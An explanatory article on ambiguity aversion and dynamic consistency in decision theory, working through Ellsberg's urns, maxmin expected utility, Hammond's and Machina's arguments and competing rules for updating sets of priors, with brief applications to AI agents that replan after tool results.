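# Dynamic inconsistency of ambiguity-averse agents in multi-step tasks

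## What are ambiguity aversion and dynamic consistency?

In decision theory, *ambiguity aversion* is an agent's preference for options whose odds it knows over options whose odds it doesn't know. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. *Dynamic consistency* means that the plan an agent judged best at the start still seems best to it after it learns something it had planned for. The two are hard to combine. An agent that guards against the worst of several possible probability distributions can make a plan, observe something it had planned for, and then prefer to do something else.

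### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call uncertainty *risk* when the odds are known, as in a bet on a fair roulette wheel, and *ambiguity* when they are not, as in a bet on the outcome of a research project or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

Many theorists doubted that the distinction affected behaviour. Their best argument came from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that an agent whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if it had one probability distribution over events and chose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. On this view, even an agent with no statistics has probabilities for events, and an observer can infer them from its bets. The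 result relies heavily on one axiom, the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which reasonable people break that principle. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are either red or black. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the bettor does not know the mix in the other. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins 100 dollars. Most people whom Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred the known urn for both colours. Preferring the known urn for red implies that the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is below one half, and preferring it for black implies the same for black. The two probabilities must add up to one,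 so no probability distribution fits both preferences.

The other problem uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg offered a choice between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV (payoffs in dollars).

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

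People very often chose I over II and IV over III. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with 100 dollars added on yellow, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. If people choose the bet they think is more likely to win, choosing I over II means they consider red more probable than black. They should then also consider "red or yellow" more probable than "black or yellow", but choosing IV over III means the opposite. The contradiction holds for any prize size because it depends only on the probabilities.

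Ambiguity aversion is common, but there are exceptions. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues rather than running a controlled experiment, and their answers varied. A minority preferred the unknown odds, some obeyed the axioms throughout, and some, including Savage, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Later laboratory results are also mixed, according to *Decision theory under uncertainty*, a survey by Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009). Several experiments found clear ambiguity aversion, but Heath and Tversky found that people tend to seek ambiguity in domains where they feel competent, and Fox and Tversky found that the aversion disappears when people price one bet without seeing the other.

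### Many priors and the worst case

A *prior* is a probability distribution that an agent holds before it makes any observations. The bettor in Ellsberg's three-colour problem knows that red has probability 1/3, that black has some probability between 0 and 2/3, and that yellow has the rest. Many priors fit this information, and an agent can work directly with this *set of priors* instead of choosing one.

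Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule for doing so. For an option f, a utility function u and a set of priors C, the agent computes the expected utility of f under every prior in C and keeps the lowest figure:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

It then picks the option with the highest V. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*, and V(f) is the option's *guaranteed value*, since the agent can expect at least that much whichever prior in the set is right.

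An insurance example from Etner and colleagues, with the amounts scaled up, illustrates the rule. A household has 1,500 dollars, may lose 500 of it, and believes the probability of the loss is between 1/3 and 1/2. Its utility equals the amount of money it has.

- Without insurance, the expected wealth lies between 1,250 and 1,333, so the guaranteed value is 1,250.
- With full insurance at a premium of 200, wealth is 1,300 under every prior, so the household insures.

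A household certain that the probability was 1/3 would have kept its 200 dollars. Maxmin expected utility is generally less pessimistic than an older criterion, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, which scores an option by its worst *outcome*. For the uninsured household, that is 1,000. Maxmin expected utility uses the worst *average* over the priors in the set, so with only one prior it is ordinary expected utility.

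The same calculation reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. If a win counts as 1, bet I is worth 1/3 and bet IV is worth 2/3 under every prior. Bet II is worth 0 under its worst prior, in which the urn has no black balls, and bet III is worth 1/3 under its worst prior, in which the urn has no yellow balls. The agent therefore prefers I to II and IV to III. An agent of this kind has no fixed pessimistic opinion about the urn, because the worst prior depends on the bet.

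Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy five axioms, two of which are distinctive. Under *uncertainty aversion*, an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in the unknown red-and-black urn is a hedge, because it gives an even chance of winning regardless of the urn's contents. *Certainty-independence*, a weakened form of the usual independence axiom, says that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change their ranking. The ranking stays the same because a sure payoff provides no hedge.

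The theorem does not specify where the set of priors C comes from. C helps describe the agent's choices and, like Savage's subjective probabilities, need not match the evidence. Etner and colleagues point out that any one choice a maxmin agent makes is consistent with some single prior, so an observer needs at least two choices, as in Ellsberg's pairs, to tell it from an ordinary expected-utility agent.

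### Plans, dynamic consistency and consequentialism

So far every choice has been a single bet. Now suppose a technician must decide whether to replace a pump after seeing a warning light turn red or green. A *plan* is a choice made in advance for every observation the agent may receive, such as "replace if red, keep if green". With two observations and two actions, there are four plans. The *information structure* describes which observations can arrive and when, and can be drawn as a branching tree.

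Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe dynamic consistency as the requirement that an agent respect its best plan "when a planned-for contingency arises". They add that the chosen plan should then be compared only with available plans that lead to the same results in every other contingency. Their reason is that a bettor who divides a fixed budget among several events will wish, once one of them has happened, that the whole budget had gone on it. This regret is not a sign of inconsistency, because the all-in bet would have paid nothing had another event occurred.

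In this literature, *consequentialism* is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name. A consequentialist agent chooses at every point as if the rest of the decision tree were the whole problem. Etner and colleagues split the idea into two conditions. First, the agent's preferences after an observation depend only on what it has observed, and not, for instance, on its earlier plans or the options it once had. Second, payoffs in circumstances that the observation has ruled out don't affect those preferences. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) adopts nearly the same pair of conditions as its axiom of conditional preference. Consequentialism sounds like common sense, since a technician who sees a red light seems to have no reason to care what would have happened under a green one.

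### The Bayesian benchmark

An agent that has a single prior, maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule satisfies both properties. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pumps are faulty. The light turns red for 180 of the faulty pumps and for 80 of the 800 sound ones. Replacing a pump costs 30, and keeping a faulty one costs 100.

Of 1,000 pumps, 260 show red. Replacing these costs 7,800, and keeping them costs 18,000, since 180 will fail. The other 740 show green. Replacing those costs 22,200, and keeping them costs 2,000. The best plan is to replace on red and keep on green, at a total of 9,800, or 9.80 a pump. Now the light on one pump turns red. By Bayes' rule the probability of a fault is 180/260, about 69 per cent, so keeping the pump costs about 69 on average and replacing it costs 30. The technician replaces it, as planned. These two costs are the earlier totals of 18,000 and 7,800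 divided by 260.

The general reason is the *law of iterated expectations*. For any plan f,

E[u(f)] = Σ P(o) · E[u(f) | o], summing over the possible observations o.

The agent's actions after observation o affect only the term for o, and the factor P(o) is a positive constant. Maximizing the sum therefore means maximizing each conditional expectation, so the plan that was best in advance is still best at every branch, which is what dynamic consistency requires. Consequentialism also holds, because the conditional expectation after o gives no weight to anything outside o. Epstein and Schneider describe it as well known that agents whose preferences follow expected utility at every point are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the main justification for that rule.

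A maxmin agent values a plan by its expected utility under the worst prior in the agent's set. That prior may differ from the worst prior for the branch that remains after an observation, so the agent cannot always evaluate each branch separately. Hanany and Klibanoff give a 120-ball urn problem in which the agent's choice reverses for this reason. Some sets of priors, which Epstein and Schneider call rectangular, avoid the reversal. There is also no agreed counterpart to Bayes' rule for updating a set of priors.

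### Replanning and inconsistency

*Replanning* means solving the remaining problem afresh after an observation. It is often harmless. For example, the technician who sees a red light and recalculates from the beginning is replanning, but chooses the same action as the plan. Changing one's mind about an action is harmless too. Without the light, the technician would keep the pump, because keeping it costs 20 on average and replacing it costs 30. After seeing a red light, the technician replaces it. Information is useful because it can change which action is best, and the plan already included replacing the pump if the light was red.

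A different case arises when something happens that no branch of the plan covered, such as the technician opening the pump room and finding it flooded. Decision theorists use the term *unforeseen contingencies* for events the agent could not describe when it decided. Classical models leave these events out because they start from a complete list of possible futures, which Etner and colleagues call an important limitation. A new plan for the flooded room does not contradict the old plan, which did not cover floods.

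Dynamic inconsistency is narrower than either. A dynamically inconsistent agent anticipates an observation and strictly prefers one plan for responding to it, but prefers an alternative once it sees the observation. The initial preference must be strict because Hanany and Klibanoff see a case for letting an agent that was indifferent between two plans settle the tie differently later. An observer therefore can't conclude much from a record of an agent changing course without also knowing what the agent expected to see and how it ranked the options beforehand.

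The question of dynamic consistency arises for AI agents because they choose again after each observation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the agent proper, a language model that decides on the next action, from the *harness*, the software that carries the actions out. Suppose the task is to repair a program. The model writes a short plan and then a *tool call*, a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the output to the model's text. The model reads all of that text and decides on the next call, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times. Each test result is an observation, usually one that the model could have foreseen. Unless the harness enforces the plan, only the plan's wording in the text ties later choices to the earlier one. The paper also describes agents that drift from their goal or lose track of earlier decisions on long tasks.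 Better memory might fix those problems, but it would not fix dynamic inconsistency, since an agent that chooses by the worst case can remember its plan word for word and still prefer to do something else.

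## Why can a worst-case agent's plan and its later choice disagree?

Hanany and Klibanoff show how such a reversal comes about by adding a single announcement to Ellsberg's three-colour problem.

### The urn example

An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in a proportion the agent does not know. The agent's set of priors contains every distribution of the form

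(black, red, yellow) = (1/3, a, 2/3 − a), with a between 1/4 and 5/12.

The agent is sure that 40 balls are black and thinks there could be anywhere from 30 to 50 red balls. The number of yellow balls falls from 50 to 30 as the number of red balls rises. Utility equals the payoff.

Someone draws a ball at random, looks at it and announces either "yellow" or "not yellow". After "not yellow", the agent bets on black or on red, and a correct bet pays 1. After "yellow", the agent makes no choice and receives 0 in problem 1 or 1 in problem 2. The agent knows the rules and which problem it faces before the draw.

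A plan therefore only specifies which colour to bet on after "not yellow". Every payoff is 0 or 1, so a plan's expected utility is the total probability of the colours on which it pays 1.

| Problem | Plan | Pays 1 on | Expected utility | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet on black | black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Bet on red | red | a | 1/4 (30 red balls) |
| 2 | Bet on black | black or yellow | 1 − a | 7/12 (50 red balls) |
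| 2 | Bet on red | red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent plans to bet on black in problem 1 and on red in problem 2, preferring each bet by a margin of 1/12. These are Ellsberg's choices again. The announcement does not affect them at this stage, because in each problem the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.

### After "not yellow"

Now the announcer says "not yellow". The ball is therefore black or red, and a bet on either color pays 1 if the ball is that color. This holds in both problem 1 and problem 2, because they differed only in what a yellow ball would pay.

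An agent that satisfies consequentialism treats what remains as the whole problem, so it must make the same bet in both problems. But it had planned different bets, so betting on black breaks its plan for problem 2 and betting on red breaks its plan for problem 1. Hanany and Klibanoff describe this using *backward induction*, which solves the last choice first and works back to the start. Backward induction requires the agent to cut the decision tree at the point after "not yellow", which leaves identical trees in the two problems.

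This argument holds for any updating rule that makes the agent's new beliefs depend only on its old beliefs and the announcement. The agent may keep all its priors after the announcement, discard some or adopt new ones, but its new beliefs are the same in both problems. The rule only determines which plan the agent breaks. Under full Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, it breaks the plan for problem 2.

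An agent that thought black and red exactly equally likely after the announcement would be indifferent between the bets, and could follow both plans without ever preferring to deviate. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option that pays 19/36, about 0.53, on black or red, and the usual amount on yellow. At planning time this option has a guaranteed value of about 0.31 in problem 1 and 0.65 in problem 2, so the best plans don't change. After "not yellow" it pays a sure 0.53, which beats an even chance of 1. To stick to both plans, the agent would have to think black at least 19/36 likely in problem 1 and red at least 19/36 likely in problem 2, but the same beliefs can't satisfy both conditions.

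### The hedge that disappears

The disagreement comes from the payoff on yellow in problem 2. With that payoff, a bet on red wins on 80 balls however they are split between red and yellow, because fewer red balls means more yellow ones. The yellow payoff therefore hedges the bet on red. It does not hedge a bet on black, which wins on the 40 black balls plus an uncertain number of yellow ones.

One can measure the value of the hedge by scoring each branch separately. The urn has at least 30 red balls and at least 30 yellow balls, so in the worst case each of these branches contributes 1/4 to the value of the red bet, for a total of 1/2. But red and yellow must total 80 balls, so no urn in the agent's set has 30 of each, and the true guaranteed value is 2/3. The hedge is worth the difference, 1/6. For the bet on black, scoring the branches separately gives 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12, which equals its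 guaranteed value. So in problem 2, an agent that scores the branches separately ranks black above red, by 7/12 to 1/2, while an agent that scores whole plans ranks red above black, by 2/3 to 7/12.

In general, for a plan whose expected utility under prior p is the sum of two branch terms A(p) and B(p),

min over p of [A(p) + B(p)] ≥ min over p of A(p) + min over p of B(p).

With one prior, the two sides are equal, which is why the technician with the faulty pumps could evaluate the red light on its own. With a set of priors, the left side can be larger, because the prior that is worst for one branch may be good for the other.

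Once the announcer has said "not yellow", the yellow payoff is no longer possible. An agent that looks only forward ignores it and is left with an unprotected bet on an uncertain number of red balls. Whether this is a mistake is disputed. The yellow payoff can no longer protect the agent, but an agent that predictably switches to black in problem 2 has, from the planning standpoint, exchanged a guarantee of 2/3 for one of 7/12.

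### The same problem with a tool call

Suppose an AI agent has to resolve an incident in which customers cannot log in. Of 120 similar incidents, a bad configuration file caused 40. The other 80 came from either a software bug or an outage at an outside login provider. The records don't separate these two causes, but other evidence puts the number caused by bugs between 30 and 50. The agent has time for one repair, either restoring the file or patching the bug. Before choosing, it calls a tool that checks whether the provider is up.

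In problem 1 there is no backup provider, so an outage leaves the incident open whatever the agent does. In problem 2 a backup takes over during an outage and the incident closes by itself. An agent that judges repairs by their worst case plans to restore the file in problem 1 and to patch the bug in problem 2. The guaranteed values are the same as in the urn. The agent then learns from the tool that the provider is up.

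The backup no longer affects which repair will work. An agent that solves the remaining problem from scratch will therefore choose the same repair in both cases and depart from one of its plans. Under full Bayesian updating, an engineer reading the log of problem 2 would see the agent plan a patch for a particular tool result, receive that result, and restore the file instead.

### Hammond's argument

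The economist Peter Hammond had shown that the conflict goes well beyond urns. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considered an agent's behaviour across all finite decision trees at once. These trees can contain choices, lotteries with known probabilities and events with unknown ones. He imposed three conditions:

- The agent's behaviour is defined in every such tree.
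- The agent behaves the same way at a decision point whether it belongs to a larger tree or the tree starts there.
- The consequences the agent ends up choosing depend only on which consequences are available, and not on the shape of the tree.

From these he derived the independence axiom and a version of the sure-thing principle. If a continuity condition is added, the agent must maximise expected utility.

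Hammond calls his second condition consistency, but it requires treating a subtree as a complete problem, which later writers call consequentialism. The third condition is the one that ties the plan to the later choice. In the urn, betting before the announcement and betting after it lead to the same possible payoffs for each colour. The third condition therefore requires an agent that chooses black in problem 1 and red in problem 2 when betting early to do the same when betting late. The second condition requires it to make the same bet in both problems when betting late, so an agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot satisfy both conditions.

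Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the result in terms of regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, rather than over bad luck. His example, from Savage, is a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such regret in every finite tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle. He notes that this excludes the preferences in the work that Ellsberg inspired, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

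The argument depends on the words "every finite tree", which require the agent to have a settled way of behaving for every possible order of news, including orders it will never meet. Someone can accept the second and third conditions for the trees an agent actually faces without being committed to the conclusion.

### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued against the idea that a branch that did not occur should stop mattering. He was writing about lotteries with known probabilities, but the argument also applies to ambiguity. If an agent's preferences do not separate across events to begin with, it makes little sense to impose separation once an event has occurred. On Machina's view, a risk that the agent bore and that came to nothing is gone because the agent has consumed it, not because it is irrelevant.

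His rule has the agent choose after an observation as though it were still at the start, filling in the unrealised branch with what the plan would have paid there. In problem 2 the agent enters 1 for yellow, compares 2/3 for red with 7/12 for black, and bets on red. In problem 1 it enters 0 for yellow, compares 1/3 for black with 1/4 for red, and bets on black. It follows both plans but gives up consequentialism, because its choice depends on payoffs in a branch that did not occur.

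Critics object to dropping consequentialism so that the agent keeps to its plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use the same 120-ball urn but let the agent decide beforehand whether to pay a fixed sum to improve the payoff on yellow. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the money is gone and the improvement is worthless. Yet an agent that keeps to its plan bets on red if it paid and on black if it didn't, which looks like the sunk-cost fallacy. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that this kind of agent is supposed to let its past choices count, so the objection only expresses a preference for other models. However, he shares some of these misgivings about dropping consequentialism, and the example does show that the agent's choice can depend on facts that no longer affect what it will receive.

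### Epstein and Le Breton's theorem

Machina's rule, which lets later preferences depend on forgone payoffs, does not make room for ambiguity aversion in general. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, applied the rule in a setting without given probabilities. They assumed that the agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after an observation, and showed that the agent must still act on a single probability distribution. It therefore can't make Ellsberg's choices. It need not maximise expected utility, because the theorem restricts its beliefs but leaves it some freedom in how it weighs known risks.

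In the urn example, a maxmin agent who follows Machina's rule has preferences after "not yellow" that violate one of Savage's axioms, which Epstein and Le Breton retained. Under this axiom, the size of the prize does not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. Suppose the prize for a correct bet in problem 2 rises from 1 to 4 while a yellow ball still pays 1. The bet on red now has a guaranteed value of 17/12 and the bet on black 19/12, so the agent switches to black. The switch happens because a yellow payoff of 1 is too small to hedge a bet of 4.

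Ghirardato's later paper *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) formally proves the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating in a fully subjective setting, where no probabilities are given at the outset. Tallon and Vergnaud's *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* weakens the dynamic consistency condition in Hammond's argument. The full sure-thing principle then no longer follows, and some alternatives to expected utility are allowed, but Ellsberg's choices are still ruled out.

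### What each remedy gives up

Siniscalchi's title refers to three properties theorists would like: full generality in attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. A theory can have any two in full, or all three in part. The urn argument also assumes *reduction*, meaning that the agent cares only about which payoff each colour brings and not about the order in which news and choices arrive.

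Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, identifies a further assumption, that the agent expects exactly the announcements in the theorist's tree. Hill's example is an investor in a drug company running a trial. The theorist supposes that the company will report whether the drug's performance is bad or not. The investor may think that it could also report nothing, so her advance choice has to cover both silence and "not bad". She can prefer one investment after silence and the other after "not bad", and her advance choice will then match only one of these preferences.

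Hill also proves that if an agent expects exactly the theorist's announcements and is dynamically consistent in his sense, its beliefs can't produce Ellsberg's choices. His remedy is therefore most useful when an agent is unsure what it could learn. It helps less with the urn, where the agent knows both possible announcements. There Hill would have to say that an agent with these priors doesn't really expect only those two.

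| Remedy | Assumption given up |
|---|---|
| Epstein and Schneider allow only rectangular sets of priors | Any set of priors is allowed, and consistency holds for every event |
| Hanany and Klibanoff let updating depend on the plan and the available options | Consequentialism |
| Consistent planning: the agent foresees its later choices and plans around them | Dynamic consistency |
| Wang and Hayashi let the order of news matter | Reduction |
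| Hill applies consistency to the news the agent itself expects | The agent expects exactly the theorist's announcements |
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat Ellsberg's choices as a mistake | Ambiguity aversion is rational |

Siniscalchi (2010) works out consistent planning in detail in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. Machina's rule preserves the whole ranking of plans, but Hanany and Klibanoff found that no updating rule for maxmin agents can do so, so their condition covers only the chosen plan. Giving up reduction, as Wang and Hayashi do, does not recover Ellsberg's choices in the urn, because an agent that keeps consequentialism still bets the same way in both problems after learning that the ball is not yellow.

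## How does the updating rule decide which plan is broken?

An agent that looks only forward has two plans for the urn and one later choice, so it must break one of the plans. Which one it breaks depends on how it revises its set of priors after hearing "not yellow". *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) describes a revision in which the agent first discards any priors that the observation has made implausible, then applies Bayes' rule to each remaining prior. The two best-known rules differ only in how much of the set the agent discards.

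### Two rules on the urn

Let C be the set of priors and E the event that the agent observes. Under *full Bayesian updating* the agent discards nothing, and its new set is

Updating on an event E replaces the set of priors C with C_E = { p(· | E) : p in C }, where p(s | E) = p(s) / p(E) for every outcome s in E.

Under *maximum-likelihood updating* the agent narrows C to the priors that gave E the highest probability,

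C*(E) = { p in C : p(E) ≥ q(E) for every q in C },

and applies Bayes' rule only to those.

In the urn example, E is "not yellow", which has probability 1/3 + a, so by Bayes' rule the chance of black is (1/3) / (1/3 + a). Counting balls gives the same result. With 30 red balls in the urn, 40 of the 70 non-yellow balls are black, so the chance is 4/7. With 50 red balls, it is 40/90, or 4/9.

| Rule | Red balls still considered possible | Chance of black | Worst case for black | Worst case for red | Bet | Broken plan |
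|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 30 to 50 | 4/9 to 4/7 | 4/9 | 3/7 | black | problem 2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 50 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | red | problem 1 |

The full Bayesian agent prefers black by only 1/63, but the preference is strict and contradicts its plan for problem 2, as Hanany and Klibanoff point out. The maximum-likelihood agent treats the announcement as evidence about the urn. "Not yellow" had probability 3/4 if there were 50 red balls and only 7/12 if there were 30, so the agent assumes there are 50, bets on red and breaks its plan for problem 1. Judged from the planning stage, each agent loses 1/12 of guaranteed value in the problem where it deviates.

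In the login incident, whether or not there is a backup provider, the full Bayesian agent restores the configuration file and the maximum-likelihood agent patches the bug. An engineer who knew the agent's priors but not its updating rule could not predict which plan it would abandon.

An agent can also break both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff add an option that pays a sure 19/36 (about 0.53) after "not yellow". The full Bayesian agent values this option more than either bet, so it takes the option in both problems, although it had planned to bet on black in one and red in the other. The maximum-likelihood agent values red at 5/9 (about 0.56), so it still bets on red.

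### What each rule assumes about the yellow ball

An agent with a single prior can work out what it will prefer after E by comparing, in advance, two plans that pay the same amount outside E. The size of that amount makes no difference to this agent, by the sure-thing principle, but it does to a maxmin agent. Suppose both bets on the urn pay y if the ball is yellow, with y between 0 and 1. At planning time the bet on black is worth 1/3 + y/4 and the bet on red is worth 1/4 + 5y/12, so the maxmin agent prefers black if y is below 1/2 and red if it is above. In problem 1, y is 0, and in problem 2 it is 1.

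After the announcement, an agent that satisfies consequentialism ignores the actual value of y. It still ranks the bets as it would have in advance for some value of y, and the axioms behind the two rules amount to different choices of that value.

The axiom for full Bayesian updating comes from *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002). It requires that if the agent is indifferent between an uncertain option and a sure amount x after E, then in advance it was also indifferent between x and a plan that pays the same as the option if E occurs and x otherwise. Pires proves that a maxmin agent whose priors all give E a positive probability satisfies this axiom exactly when it uses full Bayesian updating. In the urn, the bet on black is worth 4/9 after the announcement. In advance, a bet on black that also pays 4/9 on yellow is worth 1/3 + (1/4)(4/9), which is also 4/9. The same calculation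 for red gives 3/7. Both amounts are below 1/2, so the agent ranks the bets as it did in problem 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived maximum-likelihood updating from the more pessimistic assumption that the agent ranks options after E as if it would have received the best possible prize outside E. They interpret the agent as disappointed that E happened. The best prize in the urn problems is 1, so the agent ranks the bets as it did in problem 2. Pires notes that Gilboa had earlier used a rule that fills in the worst prize outside E instead. That rule would make the agent bet on black and keep its plan for problem 1.

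Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof covers only agents that can also be described by a non-additive probability, a measure under which the probabilities of separate events need not add up. The urn's set of priors fits this description, but many sets do not. Cheng gives an example with three outcomes and a set made up of three priors and all their mixtures. One prior treats the outcomes as equally likely. The other two give the third outcome a probability of 1/2 and put the rest entirely on the first outcome or entirely on the second. When the agent learns that the third outcome did not happen, maximum-likelihood updating leaves only the prior with equal odds, so a bet of 1 on the first outcome is worth 1/2. The axiom therefore requires the bet and a sure 1/2 to have been equally good in advance when both pay 1 on the third outcome, but they were worth 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. They become equally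 good only if the third outcome pays 2 or more. Cheng therefore replaces the best prize with a "sufficiently good" one, whose size depends on the option and the event, and proves that the amended axiom characterises maximum-likelihood updating for maxmin agents in general.

Under these axioms, each rule guarantees consistency only for some comparisons. A full Bayesian agent keeps its advance preference between an uncertain option and a sure amount if the same sure amount would have been paid outside E. A maximum-likelihood agent keeps its advance preference when the branch that did not occur would have paid very well. Neither guarantee covers all comparisons between two uncertain options, such as the bets on red and black.

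Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, reach full Bayesian updating by another route. Their agent has two rankings. The objective ranking puts one option above another only when every prior agrees, so it often gives no answer. The subjective ranking always gives one, because the agent sometimes has to choose. Two axioms link the objective ranking before E to the subjective ranking after it:

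- If two plans differ only inside E and every prior favours one of them in advance, the agent also favours that one after E.
- If the priors do not all favour an uncertain option over a sure amount in advance, with that sure amount paid outside E in both cases, the agent takes the sure amount after E.

Under some mild conditions, these axioms imply that after E the agent updates every prior and chooses by its worst case. Faro and Lefort thus derive the worst-case choice after E that Pires had assumed.

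They argue that such an agent need not be dynamically consistent, because its preferences are incomplete and it turns to the worst case only when it has to choose. The urn example fits this description. In both problems, black does better than red if there are fewer than 40 red balls and worse if there are more, so the priors disagree about which is better both before and after the announcement. The agent never reverses a judgment on which all its priors agreed, but its reversal in problem 2 still leaves it worse off.

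### Objections to both rules

The main objection to full Bayesian updating is that the agent never learns which of its priors are implausible. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) imagines an investor, Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. They put the chance of growth at 7/12, 1/6 and 1/12. Kate then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. Under full Bayesian updating, she takes the expert who thought growth more likely than not as seriously as the other two. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she listens only to the expert who said 1/12, and ignores the one who said 1/6, even though that expert had given a probability of 5/6 to the economy not growing.

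Pires concedes that keeping priors that gave the observation a very small probability can look extreme. She argues that an agent that chooses by its worst case is conservative, and would not reject a prior unless it was sure the prior was wrong.

That caution can stop the agent from learning anything. Suppose an urn holds one white ball, one black ball and a third that is either white or black, and the agent repeatedly draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back. If its set of priors includes every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black, one of those priors sets that probability to 0. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0, so after a thousand black draws in a row the agent would still value a bet on black at 1/3, as it did before the first draw. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) points out that leaving such priors out of the initial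 set solves this problem.

Heyen uses the same kind of urn to show how maximum-likelihood updating can go wrong. Now there are two urns, each with one white ball, one black ball and a third ball of unknown colour. A fair coin decided the colour of the third ball in the "risky" urn. The agent has no idea how the third ball in the "ambiguous" urn was chosen, and again considers every probability from 0 to 1. Utility equals the payoff, and a bet on black pays 1 if the next ball is black.

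Before any draws, the bet is worth 1/2 on the risky urn and 1/3 on the ambiguous one, so the agent prefers the risky urn. Someone then draws one ball from each urn, shows that both are black and puts them back. The chance that the risky urn's third ball is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the bet on that urn is now worth 5/9, or about 0.56.

For the ambiguous urn, Heyen applies a softened rule that discards a prior only if it gave the observation less than 4/5 of the highest probability that any prior in the set gave it. The best-fitting prior assigns probability 1 to the third ball being black, and gave a black draw a probability of 2/3. After updating, the remaining priors put the probability that the third ball is black between 3/4 and 1, so the bet is worth 7/12, or about 0.58, in the worst case. The agent now prefers the ambiguous urn to the one with known odds, although it has seen the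 same evidence from both. Under the strict rule, it would be certain that the third ball is black and would value the bet at 2/3.

Heyen does not count this as dynamic inconsistency, because the agent only chooses its next bet and never makes a plan. It happens because a larger set of priors contains more extreme ones, which often fit a short run of evidence best. A second agent that considers only probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 is at first more willing to bet on the ambiguous urn, valuing the bet at 5/12 where the first agent values it at 1/3. After one black draw it is less willing, valuing the bet at about 0.52 where the first agent values it at about 0.58. Lowering the cut-off from 4/5 to anything below 3/4 would prevent the agent from switching urns here. However, Heyen proves that for every positive cut-off, the same problem occurs with some larger urn and some run of draws.

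### Rules in between

In Kovach's *partial Bayesian updating*, the agent keeps a prior p if

p(E) ≥ ρ · max over q in C of q(E),

and applies Bayes' rule to the priors it keeps. A threshold ρ of 0 gives full Bayesian updating and a threshold of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. Heyen's softened rule has the same form, but Kovach allows ρ to vary with the event.

Cheng's *relative maximum likelihood* has no threshold. The agent shrinks the whole set towards its best-fitting part,

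C_α(E) = α C*(E) + (1 − α) C,

where a weight α of 0 gives full Bayesian updating and a weight of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating.

In the urn example, both rules raise the minimum number of red balls that the agent considers possible. If that minimum is below 32, the agent bets on black, and if it is above 32, the agent bets on red. At 32, red has a chance of 32/72, or 4/9, which equals the worst case for black. The minimum is 32 when the threshold ρ is 0.8 in Kovach's rule or the weight α is 0.1 in Cheng's. The agent is then indifferent between the bets, but if the sure 19/36 is available, it takes that and breaks both plans.

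The two rules can differ when the set of priors has more than one dimension. Kovach's agent never discards a prior that fitted the observation better than one it keeps, but Cheng's can. Kovach gives an example in which Cheng's rule, relative maximum likelihood, discards a prior that gave the observation a probability of 0.80 and keeps one that gave it 0.65.

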